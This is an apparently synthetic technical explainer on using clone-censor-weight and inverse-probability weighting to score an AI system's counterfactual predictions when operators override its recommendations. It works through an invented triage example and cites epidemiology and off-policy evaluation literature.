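# Scoring an AI system's counterfactual predictions from deployment logs with clone-censor-weight methods

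## Why predictions about actions not taken are hard to score

Clone-censor-weight methods are statistical techniques from epidemiology for estimating what would have happened if everyone in a set of records had followed one stated rule. Epidemiologists use them on medical records, in which patients and their doctors decide when to start, stop or switch treatments. The methods can also help to score an AI system that recommends an action and predicts the outcome of taking it. The operator is the person or organisation that receives the recommendation and decides what to do. If the operator takes a different action, the logged decision is called an override, and the system's prediction describes a situation that never arose.

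Overrides can be frequent. In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge chose between releasing arrested people without a deposit and requiring cash bail. In some cases the judge saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a risk instrument that dozens of American jurisdictions use. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that the judge went against the recommendation in 24.5% of the 948 cases where it was shown. Disagreement was much higher in a related trial in Utah, analysed in *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026). Of all the cases in which judges saw the advice, about 64% had a recommendation to release, and 46.1% had that recommendation but ended in cash bail. The judges therefore followed a recommendation to release little more than a quarter of the time. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention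 Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) mentions a pilot in which caseworkers largely ignored a tool that suggested programmes for jobseekers.

### One outcome per case

Statisticians describe the difficulty in terms of potential outcomes. A potential outcome, usually written $Y^a$, is the outcome a case would have under action $a$, whether or not anyone took that action. A counterfactual prediction is a prediction of a potential outcome under a stated action or policy. When a judge chooses between release and cash bail, the defendant has two potential outcomes, one for each action. The judge picks one action, and the log records the outcome that followed. The other potential outcome stays unknown, and collecting more records does not reveal it. Keogh and van Geloven (2023) note in *Prediction under interventions* that once a patient has received a treatment, it is impossible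 to know how the same patient would have fared on another.

Deployment logs sometimes lack the outcome needed to score a prediction. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a microlending company whose human officers approved or refused loans. When an officer approved a loan that the AI system predicted would default, repayment data showed whether the system had been too cautious. When an officer refused a loan that the system would have approved, there was no repayment to observe, so the log could not show whether the system had been too lenient.

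In other logs, every case has an outcome, but some outcomes followed a different action from the one the prediction assumes. This problem is easier to miss than missing outcomes because the data looks complete. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) studies calls to a child welfare hotline, where staff decide whether to investigate a family and the log shows whether someone refers the family again within six months. A tool that predicts the risk without an investigation should not be scored on what happened after one. If investigations lower the risk, a correct tool will appear to overestimate it for the families who benefited.

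In the Utah trial, when judges saw a recommendation to release and followed it, 11.8% of defendants were arrested or cited for a new offence during follow-up. When judges saw the same recommendation but imposed cash bail, the figure was 14.8%. The second figure is a rate under cash bail, so it doesn't show whether release would have gone badly for those defendants. Imai and colleagues point out that nobody observed what would have happened in those cases under release.

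### A thousand cases and a misleading average

An invented example shows how large the error can be. An AI triage system recommends closing all 1,000 incoming cases without human review. For each case, it also gives a probability that closing it will fail, meaning that the case turns out to have needed attention. Of these cases, 400 are severe and 600 are mild, and the log records the severity of each. If operators close cases without review, 60% of the severe ones and 10% of the mild ones fail.

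Real systems do this kind of work in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computer networks for attacks. *CORTEX* (2025) describes an earlier tool that imitates analysts' actions to close harmless alerts automatically and escalate critical ones. In the field study *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), an AI companion gathered evidence and drafted the report on each alert, and the analysts made the final decision.

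In the invented example, operators follow the advice in 90% of mild cases but only 25% of severe ones, and send the rest to a human reviewer.

| | Severe | Mild | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Operator follows the advice | 100 | 540 | 640 |
| Operator overrides | 300 | 60 | 360 |
| Failures among followed cases | 60 | 54 | 114 |
| Failures if operators closed every case | 240 | 60 | 300 |

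Suppose the organisation is considering letting the system close cases by itself. It wants to know how good the predictions are under the rule "always follow the recommendation". This rule is the target policy, meaning the way of acting under which an evaluator wants to score the predictions. Under it, 300 of the 1,000 closures would fail, or 30%. In the logged cases where the recommendation was followed, 114 of 640 failed, or 17.8%.

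The records behind the lower figure are sound, but the figure is low because 84% of the followed cases are mild, compared with 60% of all incoming cases. The propensity is the probability that the logged decision maker took a particular action, given stated information. It was 0.25 for closing a severe case and 0.9 for closing a mild one. Severity made operators less likely to close a case and also made closing it more dangerous. Statisticians use the term confounding when one factor influences both the action and the outcome in this way. Clone-censor-weight methods correct the mixture by giving each closed severe case more weight than each closed mild one. This works here because the log records severity, but the weights could not account for a reason for overriding that operators kept to themselves.

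The distortion carries over from the failure rate to the scores that evaluators use for predictions. One common measure is the OE ratio, the observed outcome rate divided by the average predicted rate. A value of 1 means that the predictions are correct on average, and a value above 1 means that they are too low. Another is the Brier score, the average squared difference between each predicted probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise:

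$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower is better, though even an ideal forecaster rarely reaches zero, since a 60% chance comes out one way or the other.

Give the system perfect predictions: 0.6 for every severe case and 0.1 for every mild one. A severe case fails with probability 0.6 and then contributes $(0.6-1)^2 = 0.16$; otherwise it contributes $0.6^2 = 0.36$. The average is 0.24. The same sum for a mild case gives 0.09, because mild cases are easier to forecast. If operators closed all 1,000 cases, the Brier score would be

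$$0.4 \times 0.24 + 0.6 \times 0.09 = 0.150.$$

On the 640 followed cases it is

$$\frac{100 \times 0.24 + 540 \times 0.09}{640} = 0.113.$$

So the score is off by a quarter even though the predictions could not be better. If an organisation calculated a score of 0.113 from its log and then handed over all the cases, the score would worsen to 0.150, and the organisation might conclude that the system had deteriorated.

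Scoring only the followed cases can also lead a buyer to choose the wrong system. Suppose system A predicts 0.3 for severe cases and 0.1 for mild ones, while system B predicts 0.6 and 0.3. A badly underrates severe cases, and B overrates mild ones. On the followed cases, A scores 0.128 and B scores 0.147, so A looks better because lower scores are better. If every case had been closed, A would score 0.186 and B would score 0.174. A's errors are on severe cases, which operators mostly sent to review, so the log contains few outcomes that reveal them.

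The perfect predictions have an OE ratio of 1 on either set of cases, since their average falls to 17.8% on the followed cases along with the observed rate. A system that predicts 17.8% for every case also has an OE ratio of exactly 1 on the followed cases. Under the target policy, however, its ratio is 1.68, because its predictions imply 178 failures and 300 occur. The ratios differ because the operators act on severity and the system ignores it.

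Systems often lack information that their operators act on. *Counterfactual predictions under runtime confounding* (Coston, 2021) gives the example of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline staff weigh the allegations made in a call, but the agency may be unable to process those allegations fast enough to feed them to a prediction tool. The agency typically stores the allegations, so an evaluator can later adjust for information the system never had.

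Keogh and van Geloven use the term "subset approach" for scoring only the records that happened to follow the target policy, without weights. Its error can go in either direction, so an evaluator cannot make the score safe by subtracting a margin. The approach scores the perfect triage system described above too favorably. In Keogh and van Geloven's simulations, when the target policy was never to treat, it made a correctly specified model look miscalibrated and even worse than predicting the average risk for every patient.

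Using all 1,000 logged outcomes doesn't work either. If human reviewers caught every problem in the 360 overridden cases, the whole log would contain 114 failures, or 11.4%. The perfect predictions, which average 30%, would then have an OE ratio of 0.38 and seem to greatly overestimate the risk of failure.

### Scoring a population and checking one prediction

The corrected score is an average over a population. Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2025), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, write one version of it as

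$$\psi(a) = \mathrm{E}\big[(Y^a - \hat\mu(X^*))^2\big],$$

where $X^*$ is the information the system uses, $\hat\mu(X^*)$ is its prediction, and $\mathrm{E}$ stands for the average over the cases in the test population. For a yes-or-no outcome this is the Brier score under action $a$. The average includes overridden cases, for which $Y^a$ does not appear in any log. Boyer and colleagues show that an evaluator can still estimate it, given assumptions about how the logged actions came about, and that the estimate stays valid when the prediction model itself is wrong. A score that held only for correct models would not be much use.

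The estimate makes up for the missing outcomes by using observed outcomes from similar cases. In the triage example, everything it implies about the 300 severe cases that went to review comes from the 100 severe cases that operators closed. Those 100 cases are enough to recover a failure rate of 60% for the severe group, but they give no information about which of the 300 would have failed.

An operator who sent one severe case to review against the advice therefore cannot learn from this method whether that override was a mistake. The system predicted a 0.6 probability of failure if the case were closed, but a population score of 0.150 is compatible with that case being either certain to fail or harmless. Closing the case would not have tested the prediction much either, since a single failure is unsurprising at both 0.6 and 0.3. The score can inform decisions about many cases at once, such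 as whether to let the system act alone, but auditing individual overrides requires other evidence.

The score also applies to only one policy, so a question about a system's accuracy is incomplete unless it names the policy. Dickerman, Dahabreh and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting counterfactual risks under hypothetical treatment strategies*, built a model of five-year mortality from the records of 6,707 people with HIV in the health system for American veterans. Under the treatment patterns in those records, the model was well calibrated, meaning its predicted risks agreed with the observed ones. The researchers then simulated the same population under different rules for starting antiretroviral therapy. The model predicted too many deaths under the two rules that started treatment sooner, and too few when nobody received treatment. Its ability to rank patients by risk barely changed.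 The simulations used a statistical model, so the result depends on that model's assumptions, but the mechanism is plausible. Early treatment weakens the link between a patient's initial condition and death, and a prediction tool that learned the old link continues to apply it.

### Three routes to the same problem

Epidemiologists encountered the problem when they tried to predict a patient's risk under a treatment that many patients in their data did not receive. Computer scientists study it as off-policy evaluation, which *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) defines as estimating the value of a target policy from data that a different policy produced. Researchers who study risk scores in courts and lending call it the selective labels problem, after *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017). In that setting, human decisions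 determine which outcomes are recorded, so the recorded cases are not a random sample.

The three share many techniques but do not always estimate the same quantity. Off-policy evaluation usually estimates the average outcome under the new policy. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (Taufiq, 2024) uses the example of a doctor who wants to assess a new treatment from the records of patients on the standard one. In the triage example, the average outcome is the 30% failure rate. Scoring predictions also requires measuring how closely the system's probabilities match the outcomes used to calculate that rate.

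The problem now also affects AI agents built on language models. *The Replay Gap* (2026) examines tests that replay an agent's logged steps to estimate what would happen if another model took over partway through. These tests keep the situations recorded in the log, but the new model's actions would have led to different ones.

Epidemiologists were building predictions for treatments not taken well before they had a settled way to score them. Keogh and van Geloven cite a review that found 13 studies of such predictions, none of which had assessed their performance. Filling in the missing outcomes with a model of the treatment's effect makes the test partly circular, because an error in that model can affect both the predictions and the outcomes used to score them. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) relied mainly on a check of this kind and acknowledged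 the weakness. Censoring and weighting would have removed the circularity, but the study's data did not support the assumptions those techniques need.

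## How cloning, censoring and weighting work

Clone-censor-weight methods discard every logged outcome that followed an action the target policy would not have taken. They then weight the remaining cases so that together they resemble the whole log. The evaluator needs a model of how operators decide, but not of how an action changes the outcome.

For a deployment log the procedure has six steps:

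1. State the target policy precisely enough that anyone could check, decision by decision, whether a record has kept to it.
2. Copy each record once for every policy under study. Each copy is a clone, and it belongs to one policy.
3. End each clone at the first action that departs from its policy. Epidemiologists call this artificial censoring, because the analyst imposes it. Ordinary censoring happens when a record stops for some other reason, such as a customer leaving.
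4. Fit the weight model, which estimates how likely the logged decision maker was to take the action the policy prescribes, given what the log shows at that moment.
5. Weight each clone that remains by one divided by its probability of having kept to the policy so far.
6. Score the predictions on the weighted clones.

In the triage log from the previous section, which has one target policy and one decision per case, censoring removes the 360 overrides. The weight model consists of the two propensities, 0.25 for severe cases and 0.9 for mild ones. Each closed severe case therefore gets a weight of 4 and each closed mild case a weight of 1.11. The 100 severe cases now count as 400 and the 540 mild ones as 600, which is the mix that arrived. The failures become

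$$\frac{60}{0.25} + \frac{54}{0.9} = 240 + 60 = 300,$$

or 300 per 1,000, the number that would have failed if operators had closed everything. Nonomiya (2026), in *Risk-set reconstruction balance*, proves that correct weights always restore the mix in this way. At every step, the weighted records that remain reproduce the group that existed just before the censoring, for any feature of the logged history.

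Many systems advise on a case more than once. The weight is then a product over decisions:

$$W_t = \prod_{s=0}^{t} \frac{1}{P(A_s = a_s \mid \bar A_{s-1} = \bar a_{s-1}, \bar L_s)}.$$

Here $A_s$ is the action taken at decision $s$, $a_s$ is the action the policy prescribes, and $\bar L_s$ is everything logged about the case up to that decision. The bar denotes a history. If operators follow the first recommendation with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.5, a record that matches the policy at both decisions has weight $1/(0.8 \times 0.5) = 2.5$.

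In an example with 100 cases that look alike at the start, operators follow the first recommendation in 80. A second alarm then goes off in 40 of those 80 cases, and the other 40 stay quiet. Operators follow the second recommendation in half of the alarm cases and in 80% of the quiet ones. That leaves 20 alarm cases, each with a weight of $1/(0.8 \times 0.5) = 2.5$, and 32 quiet cases, each with a weight of $1/(0.8 \times 0.8) \approx 1.56$. Each group adds up to 50, so the weighted log represents 100 cases, half of them with a second alarm. A weight model that used only the starting information would give all 52 remaining cases the same weight, and alarm cases would make up 38% of the weighted log instead of half.

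The weight also depends on when the outcome occurs. A failure between the two decisions gets a weight of 1.25 because the operator had made only one choice by then.

### Why the weights recover the missing average

The argument is short for a single decision. Let $L$ be the logged variables, including the system's own inputs, and let $\pi(L) = P(A = a \mid L)$ be the propensity for the prescribed action. The symbol $\mathbf{1}(A=a)$ equals 1 when the operator took that action and 0 otherwise. Then

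$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{E}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}(A=a)\,Y}{\pi(L)}\right]
&= \mathrm{E}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}(A=a)\,Y^a}{\pi(L)}\right] \\
&= \mathrm{E}\left[\frac{P(A=a \mid L)\;\mathrm{E}[Y^a \mid L]}{\pi(L)}\right] \\
&= \mathrm{E}\big[\mathrm{E}[Y^a \mid L]\big] = \mathrm{E}[Y^a].
\end{aligned}$$

The first line replaces the observed outcome with the potential outcome, which is valid because only cases that received action $a$ count. The second line averages within each kind of case, assuming the action and the potential outcome are unrelated there, so the propensity cancels. The same steps work with the squared error $(Y - p)^2$ in place of $Y$, so the method can be used to score predictions as well as to estimate failure rates. With several decisions, the probabilities cancel one at a time, starting from the last decision and working back.

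Each line relies on an assumption. Written for every decision $s$ and every history that can arise under the policy, the four are:

- **No unmeasured confounding:** $Y^{\bar a} \perp A_s \mid \bar L_s, \bar A_{s-1} = \bar a_{s-1}$. The symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of". Among cases with the same logged history, those where the operator followed the policy and those where the operator departed from it would have fared alike under the policy.
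- **Positivity:** $P(A_s = a_s \mid \bar L_s, \bar A_{s-1} = \bar a_{s-1}) > 0$. Every kind of case had some chance of receiving the prescribed action.
- **Consistency:** if $\bar A = \bar a$, then $Y = Y^{\bar a}$. A case that received the prescribed actions shows the outcome that the policy would have produced.
- **A correct weight model:** the estimated propensities approach the true ones as the log grows.

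Keogh and van Geloven list the first three as causal assumptions and the fourth as a modelling condition. Their version of positivity also requires the probability to be below 1. An evaluator who scores a single policy can drop that requirement, because a recommendation that operators always follow has a weight of 1.

The first assumption requires data only on variables that predict both the outcome and departures from the policy (Hernán, Lanoy and colleagues, 2006, *Comparison of dynamic treatment regimes via inverse probability weighting*), not on everything the operator knew. If operators override more often on Fridays, but closures are no more likely to fail on Fridays, the weight model can omit the day of the week.

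### Weights for the overridden cases

An organisation may care most about the cases in which its operators and the system disagreed. The log supports an estimate for all 360 overridden cases together. Each followed case now has to represent only the overridden cases that resemble it, so its weight is

$$\frac{P(\text{override} \mid L)}{P(\text{follow} \mid L)}.$$

That is $0.75/0.25 = 3$ for a severe case and $0.1/0.9 = 1/9$ for a mild one. The weights add up to 360, and the failures to

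$$60 \times 3 + 54 \times \tfrac{1}{9} = 180 + 6 = 186.$$

So 51.7% of the overridden cases would have failed if operators had closed them, compared with 17.8% of the cases they did close, which means the operators in this invented log used their overrides well. The derivation changes only in the weight, which is $(1-\pi)/\pi$ instead of $1/\pi$. The cancellation then leaves a factor of $1 - \pi(L)$, the probability of an override. Dividing the result by the overall share of overrides gives the average outcome the overridden cases would have had if operators had closed them.

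Of the 300 failures under the target policy, then, the log contains only 114, and the other 186 are inferred from similar cases.

In a longer episode, the evaluator has to specify which override they mean. The weight of 2.5 in the two-decision example is the sum of three parts. The record counts 1 for itself, $0.5/0.5 = 1$ for similar cases that operators overrode at the second decision, and $(0.2/0.8) \times (1/0.5) = 0.5$ for those they overrode at the first.

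### Policies that respond to the case

A static policy prescribes the same actions for every case, while a dynamic policy adapts them to what happens. *Estimating treatment duration effects via clone-censor-weight* (Voinot, Simon-Tillaux and colleagues, 2026) gives stopping a drug after two years as an example of a static policy, and stopping it when a biomarker crosses a threshold as an example of a dynamic one. *Estimating the Comparative Effectiveness of Feeding Interventions*, a study of children in intensive care, uses the dynamic policy of feeding a patient on each day without mechanical ventilation.

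The policy "follow whatever the system advises" is also dynamic. It looks static in the triage example only because the system recommended closing all 1,000 cases. If the log held another 200 cases in which the system advised human review, an operator who sent one of those to review would be following the advice, so the record would stay in the analysis. Under the static policy "close every case", the same record would be censored at that decision.

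For a dynamic policy, the only change to the formula is that $a_s$ becomes the action the rule selects given the history. For an advice-following policy, that action is the recommendation, so the log must preserve each recommendation as the operator saw it. Keogh and van Geloven developed their method for static policies and describe the extension to dynamic ones as straightforward.

A clone that departs from the target policy stays censored even if the operator follows every later recommendation, because after an override the system is advising on a situation that the policy would not have produced. The predictions can have a similar mismatch. The system may forecast what happens if the operator closes an alert now and then does whatever operators usually do, while the target policy has the operator follow all later advice as well.

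### When one record fits two policies

Cloning is often unnecessary. Webster-Clark, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Complex Estimand of Clone-Censor-Weighting When Studying Treatment Initiation Windows*, point out that an analyst who studies one policy can use the original records. The triage example needs only censoring and weighting. Clones are also unnecessary when two policies differ at a single immediate decision. If an operator either closes an alert or sends it to review, each record fits only one policy, and the clone assigned to the other would be censored immediately.

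Cloning is useful when a record can fit several policies for a while, usually because a policy has a grace period during which the operator may wait before acting. For example, a security system might advise taking a server offline, and the organisation might want to compare "offline within 24 hours" with "leave it running". A server that is still running at hour ten fits both policies.

Baek and Yang (2026), in *An Overview of the ccwr Package for R*, trace the bookkeeping by hand for 13 lung cancer patients. One policy requires surgery within six months of diagnosis, and the other forbids surgery during that time. Three of the patients cover the main patterns:

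| Patient | Surgery | Death | Clone under "surgery within six months" | Clone under "no surgery within six months" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Day 61 | Day 300 | Runs to the death | Ends on day 61 |
| F | Day 220 | Day 320 | Ends when the six months are over | Runs to the death |
| K | None | Day 40 | Runs to the death | Runs to the death |

K's death counts once under each policy, because K died before the policies required anything different.

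The obvious alternative is to sort patients by the treatment they eventually received. K would then join the group without surgery, and so would everyone else who died while waiting for an operation. Every member of the surgery group must have survived long enough to have surgery. Epidemiologists call that guaranteed survival immortal time, and the distortion it causes immortal time bias. Voinot and colleagues derive it in a line for treatment durations. Let $T$ be the survival time, $D$ the duration a patient was observed to complete, and $T^{(d)}$ the survival time under a policy of treating for duration $d$. Up to a time limit $\tau$,

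$$\mathrm{E}[\min(T,\tau) \mid D = d] = \mathrm{E}[\min(T^{(d)},\tau) \mid T^{(d)} > d].$$

A naive comparison calculates the left side. The right side leaves out everyone who would have died before completing the treatment. The comparison is therefore biased even when nothing confounds the choice of duration.

Immortal time can change a study's conclusion. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis of a chemotherapy for ovarian cancer that applied several designs to the same question. The design with immortal time gave a hazard ratio of 0.56, meaning that the event rate with the treatment was little more than half the rate without it. A design that imitated a randomised trial gave 1.12, with a confidence interval from 0.96 to 1.28, which was consistent with the result of an actual trial. The paper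 also cites a review of 200 observational drug studies, in which over 75% had at least one avoidable bias from a misaligned starting point.

The same bias arises in the server example. If attackers break in at hour three, before anyone has acted, sorting cases by their final action attributes the breach to "leave it running". *Specifying a target trial prevents immortal time bias and other self-inflicted injuries* (Hernán, Sauer and colleagues, 2016) traces the bias to a failure to align the times when a case becomes eligible, when it is assigned to a policy, and when follow-up starts. For a system's predictions, the natural choice for all three is the moment the system issues the prediction.

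### What a grace period estimates

"Act within 24 hours" leaves the timing open, so the score depends on what happens during those hours. Under one common reading, people act as they normally would until the period ends, and anyone who has not acted by then must do so. *Grace periods in comparative effectiveness studies of sustained treatments* (Wanis et al., 2022) calls this a natural grace period strategy.

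Webster-Clark and colleagues show how this affects the weights, using three invented patients and a policy of starting an inhaled drug within 30 days of leaving hospital. Chen starts on day 0, Betty starts on day 30 and Adrianna never starts, so Adrianna's record is censored on day 30. Betty alone should represent her from then on, with a weight of 2, while Chen keeps a weight of 1. Adrianna was untreated until day 30, so she could follow the policy only by starting that day, as Betty did. Giving Betty and Chen a weight of 1.5 each would be wrong because Chen has already taken the drug for a month by then.

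In a simulated population of five million, the policy's true 90-day risk was 56.6%. Weighting only those who started at the deadline reproduced this risk, while weighting everyone who had started gave 59.1%, the risk under the impossible policy. The two methods agreed when treatment had no effect or when its effect was immediate and constant.

Because timing under the policy follows natural behaviour until the deadline, the policy differs between sites. An organisation whose staff usually act within minutes and one whose staff wait until the last hour would be scoring different policies under the same name. Webster-Clark and colleagues recommend reporting when people acted within the window. Voinot and colleagues avoid this dependence by assuming that every permitted timing leads to the same outcome, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption.

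### The link to importance sampling

In off-policy evaluation, computer scientists reweight logged decisions by a method called importance sampling. If $\pi(a \mid h)$ is the probability that the target policy takes action $a$ after history $h$, and $b(a \mid h)$ is the probability that the logged decision maker took it, the weight of a record is

$$\prod_{s} \frac{\pi(A_s \mid H_s)}{b(A_s \mid H_s)}.$$

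Censoring and weighting are importance sampling for a deterministic policy. Each numerator in the product of importance ratios is 1 if the logged action matches the policy and 0 if it doesn't. The first departure makes the whole product zero, which has the same effect as artificial censoring. If the record never departs from the policy, the product is the inverse probability weight $W_t$.

The ratio also covers policies that involve chance, such as "close 70% of severe cases at random". It also makes the grace-period weights easy to check. Until the deadline, the target policy matches the logged behaviour, so the numerator and denominator are equal and Chen's weight is 1. At the deadline, the policy requires action with probability 1, and half of those still waiting acted, so Betty's ratio is $1/0.5 = 2$.

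The practical difference is that if a randomised algorithm chose the logged actions, its designers can record the exact value of $b$ in the denominator, but if people chose them, the evaluator has to estimate it.

### Fitting the weights and measuring uncertainty

Keogh and van Geloven say that the weight model should be estimated from the validation data rather than the data used to develop the prediction model, because decision makers may behave differently in the two. In the triage example, suppose the vendor ran a pilot in which operators followed the advice in half of the severe cases. Using the pilot's propensity for severe cases would give $60/0.5 + 54/0.9 = 180$ failures instead of 300, a rate hardly above the 17.8% that the evaluator set out to correct.

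Gaber, Ghazarian and colleagues (2024) explain two ways to fit the weights in *De‐Mystifying the Clone‐Censor‐Weight Method for Causal Research Using Observational Data*. The analyst can model the action in the original records and attach the resulting weights to the clones, or create and censor the clones first and then model the probability of remaining uncensored. The second way needs a separate model for each policy, because the same action leaves one clone uncensored and censors another. If records also end for reasons other than a departure from the policy, the analyst multiplies these weights by a second set that accounts for those reasons. Voinot and colleagues tried a single regression for both kinds of censoring and found biases that varied across simulated scenarios.

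Many analysts use stabilised weights, which put another probability in the numerator so that the weights vary less. With the overall follow rate of 0.64 in the numerator, the triage weights become 2.56 and 0.71, and the weighted failure rate is still 30%. If the numerator also depends on severity, every weight equals 1 and the adjustment disappears. Baek and Yang warn of this for any analysis in which all the variables date from the start of follow-up, as they do in most single-decision logs.

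Confidence intervals need care because cloning and splitting add rows to a dataset without adding information. In Baek and Yang's example, making two clones of each of 200 simulated patients and dividing the follow-up at every event produces 22,772 rows. Two clones of one patient share a medical history and sometimes, as with K, a death, so an analyst cannot treat them as separate people. The usual solution is the bootstrap, which draws cases from the log at random with replacement, repeats the analysis on each draw, and uses the spread of the results to set the interval. Baek and Yang draw whole patients from the original data and redo the cloning, censoring, weight model and outcome analysis each time. Refitting the weight model matters because its propensities are estimates.

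### From HIV cohorts to current guidance

According to Baek and Yang, inverse probability of censoring weighting dates from work by Robins and Finkelstein in 2000. Hernán, Lanoy and colleagues combined it with artificial censoring in 2006 to compare AIDS-free survival under two dynamic treatment policies. Their summary of the method had four steps, which were to define the policies, censor, weight and compare, and did not include cloning. In *When to start treatment?* (2010), Cain and colleagues used copies so that one patient's record could be used for many policies, and gave a proof of validity that methodologists still rely on.

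The method then spread as epidemiologists began to design observational studies to imitate a hypothetical trial they had specified. Gaber and colleagues found 13 applications to cancer, ten of them published since 2020, and Nonomiya cites a review of 113 studies. Hansford and colleagues now recommend the approach when a patient's policy can't be identified at the start of follow-up. Most of this work estimates treatment effects, but Keogh and van Geloven adapted the censoring and weighting to score predictions.

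*Partitioning Time in Target Trial Emulation* (Tankpinou Zoumenou, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) shows that the standard version of the method assumes the outcome comes before the action within each time step. It censors a clone only after the step in which the clone departs from its assigned strategy, so that step's outcome still counts. This does little harm when a treatment takes longer to work than a step lasts, as with statins and weekly steps. In a deployment log, however, the operator usually acts before the outcome occurs. The triage log has only one step, so the standard version, applied literally, would censor nothing. It would use all 1,000 logged outcomes and produce the misleading 11.4% from the previous section instead of 30%.

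The corrected version ends the clone at the start of the step and includes the current action in the weight, as the product $W_t$ does. In two-step simulations where the action came before the outcome, treatment truly increased survival by 16.1 percentage points. The standard version underestimated this gain by 9.8 points, and the corrected version was off by 0.1 points. When the outcome came first, the standard version was accurate and the corrected version underestimated a gain of 12.5 points by 1.6 points. The analyst therefore has to know whether the action or the outcome comes first before choosing a version.

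The length of a step also matters. Tankpinou Zoumenou and colleagues show that no statistical procedure can recover the effect without further assumptions if steps are long enough for an action to change a case's condition and for the new condition to prompt another action within the same step. Very short steps increase the number of histories the weight model has to handle, because a variable with $k$ categories has up to $k^t$ possible histories after $t$ steps. If the log records the time of each decision and outcome, the evaluator can start a new step at each decision, which keeps the order of events clear without adding steps in which nobody decided anything.

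## Scoring calibration, ranking and error under the target policy

After weighting the remaining records, an evaluator can score the system's predictions with slightly modified versions of standard forecasting measures. As before, $p_i$ is the predicted probability of failure for case $i$ and $y_i$ is the outcome. The weight $w_i$ is 0 for any record that departed from the target policy, and $n$ is the number of cases in the log, including the overridden ones.

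The table shows why one measure is not enough. It gives the scores of four systems on the triage log under the policy of closing every case. Systems A and B are the two flawed systems from the first section, and system C predicts 0.3 for everything.

| System | Prediction for severe / mild | OE ratio | AUC | Brier score | Scaled Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.6 / 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.150 | 28.6% |
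| A | 0.3 / 0.1 | 1.67 | 0.79 | 0.186 | 11.4% |
| B | 0.6 / 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.174 | 17.1% |
| C | 0.3 / 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.210 | 0% |

The AUC measures ranking. A, B and the perfect system all rank severe cases above mild ones, so they have the same AUC, even though A's predictions imply 180 failures and B's imply 420 when 300 would occur. C's predictions imply the correct total but don't distinguish severe cases from mild ones.

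### Calibration

The counterfactual OE ratio compares the failure rate under the target policy with the average prediction:

$$\text{OE} = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i\,y_i}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i}.$$

Only the numerator needs weights, because the system issued a prediction for every case but the log lacks the relevant outcome for overridden cases. Averaging the predictions over only the followed cases gives the wrong ratio even if the weights are correct. For the perfect system, this mistake gives 30% divided by 17.8%, or 1.68.

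An OE ratio of 1 can hide errors that cancel out. To find them, the evaluator draws a calibration curve. This involves sorting the cases into groups by predicted probability and comparing each group's average prediction with its weighted failure rate. Keogh and van Geloven use ten groups of equal size. When failures happen over time, they estimate each group's rate with a weighted Kaplan–Meier curve, a standard estimate of the share of cases that have not yet failed at each moment.

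System A's calibration curve has two points. Cases with a predicted risk of 10% fail 10% of the time, and cases with a predicted risk of 30% fail 60% of the time. If the organisation let A close any case with a predicted risk below 35%, A would close all the severe cases, and the organisation could not have foreseen this from the AUC.

Weights change a point on the calibration curve only when its group mixes cases that operators treated differently. Each of A's groups contains a single severity, so the unweighted rates are already correct. C puts all cases in one group, where the unweighted failure rate among followed cases is 17.8% and the weighted rate is 30%. So unweighted calibration curves are most suspect when operators act on information the system doesn't use.

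### Ranking

The AUC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a case that fails has a higher prediction than a case that doesn't. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Boyer and colleagues estimate it under a target policy by weighting pairs of cases:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_i w_j\,y_i(1-y_j)\,\mathbf{1}(p_i > p_j)}{\sum_{i,j} w_i w_j\,y_i(1-y_j)}.$$

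A pair counts only if operators followed the policy in both cases, so its weight is the product of the two cases' weights. In the triage log, a closed severe case that failed and a closed mild case that didn't represent $4 \times 1.11 = 4.44$ such pairs. With ties counted as half, as in the table, the followed cases give an AUC of 0.73 without weighting, instead of 0.79. Severe cases make up 53% of the failures among the followed cases but would make up 80% under the policy.

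The c-index, or concordance index, extends the idea to the timing of failures. It is the probability that the case with the earlier failure had the higher prediction:

$$C(\tau) = P\big(p_i > p_j \mid T_i^{a} < T_j^{a},\ T_i^{a} \le \tau\big),$$

where $T^a$ is the time of failure under the policy and $\tau$ is the last moment of interest. The estimator has the same form as the one for the AUC, with pairs in which case $i$ failed first. Both weights stop at that failure, because neither record has to follow the policy any longer than that.

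Suppose we are scoring predictions for two servers under the policy "leave it running". Attackers break into the first at hour three, and operators take the second offline at hour ten. The pair still counts towards the c-index, because the second server had not been broken into when the first was. But it can't count towards an AUC at 24 hours, because nobody knows whether the second server would have been broken into by then if it had been left running.

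### Overall error

The weighted Brier score is

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} w_i\,(y_i - p_i)^2.$$

For the perfect triage system, the weighted score from the 640 followed records is $(100 \times 4 \times 0.24 + 540 \times 1.11 \times 0.09)/1000 = 0.150$, which is the score it would have received if operators had closed everything. When outcomes unfold over time, a failure gets its weight at the time it happened, and a case without a failure gets its weight at the time horizon.

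A raw Brier score is hard to read because it depends on how common failures are. The scaled version compares it with a null model, which assigns the average risk to every case:

$$\text{Scaled Brier} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier}}{\text{Brier of the null model}}.$$

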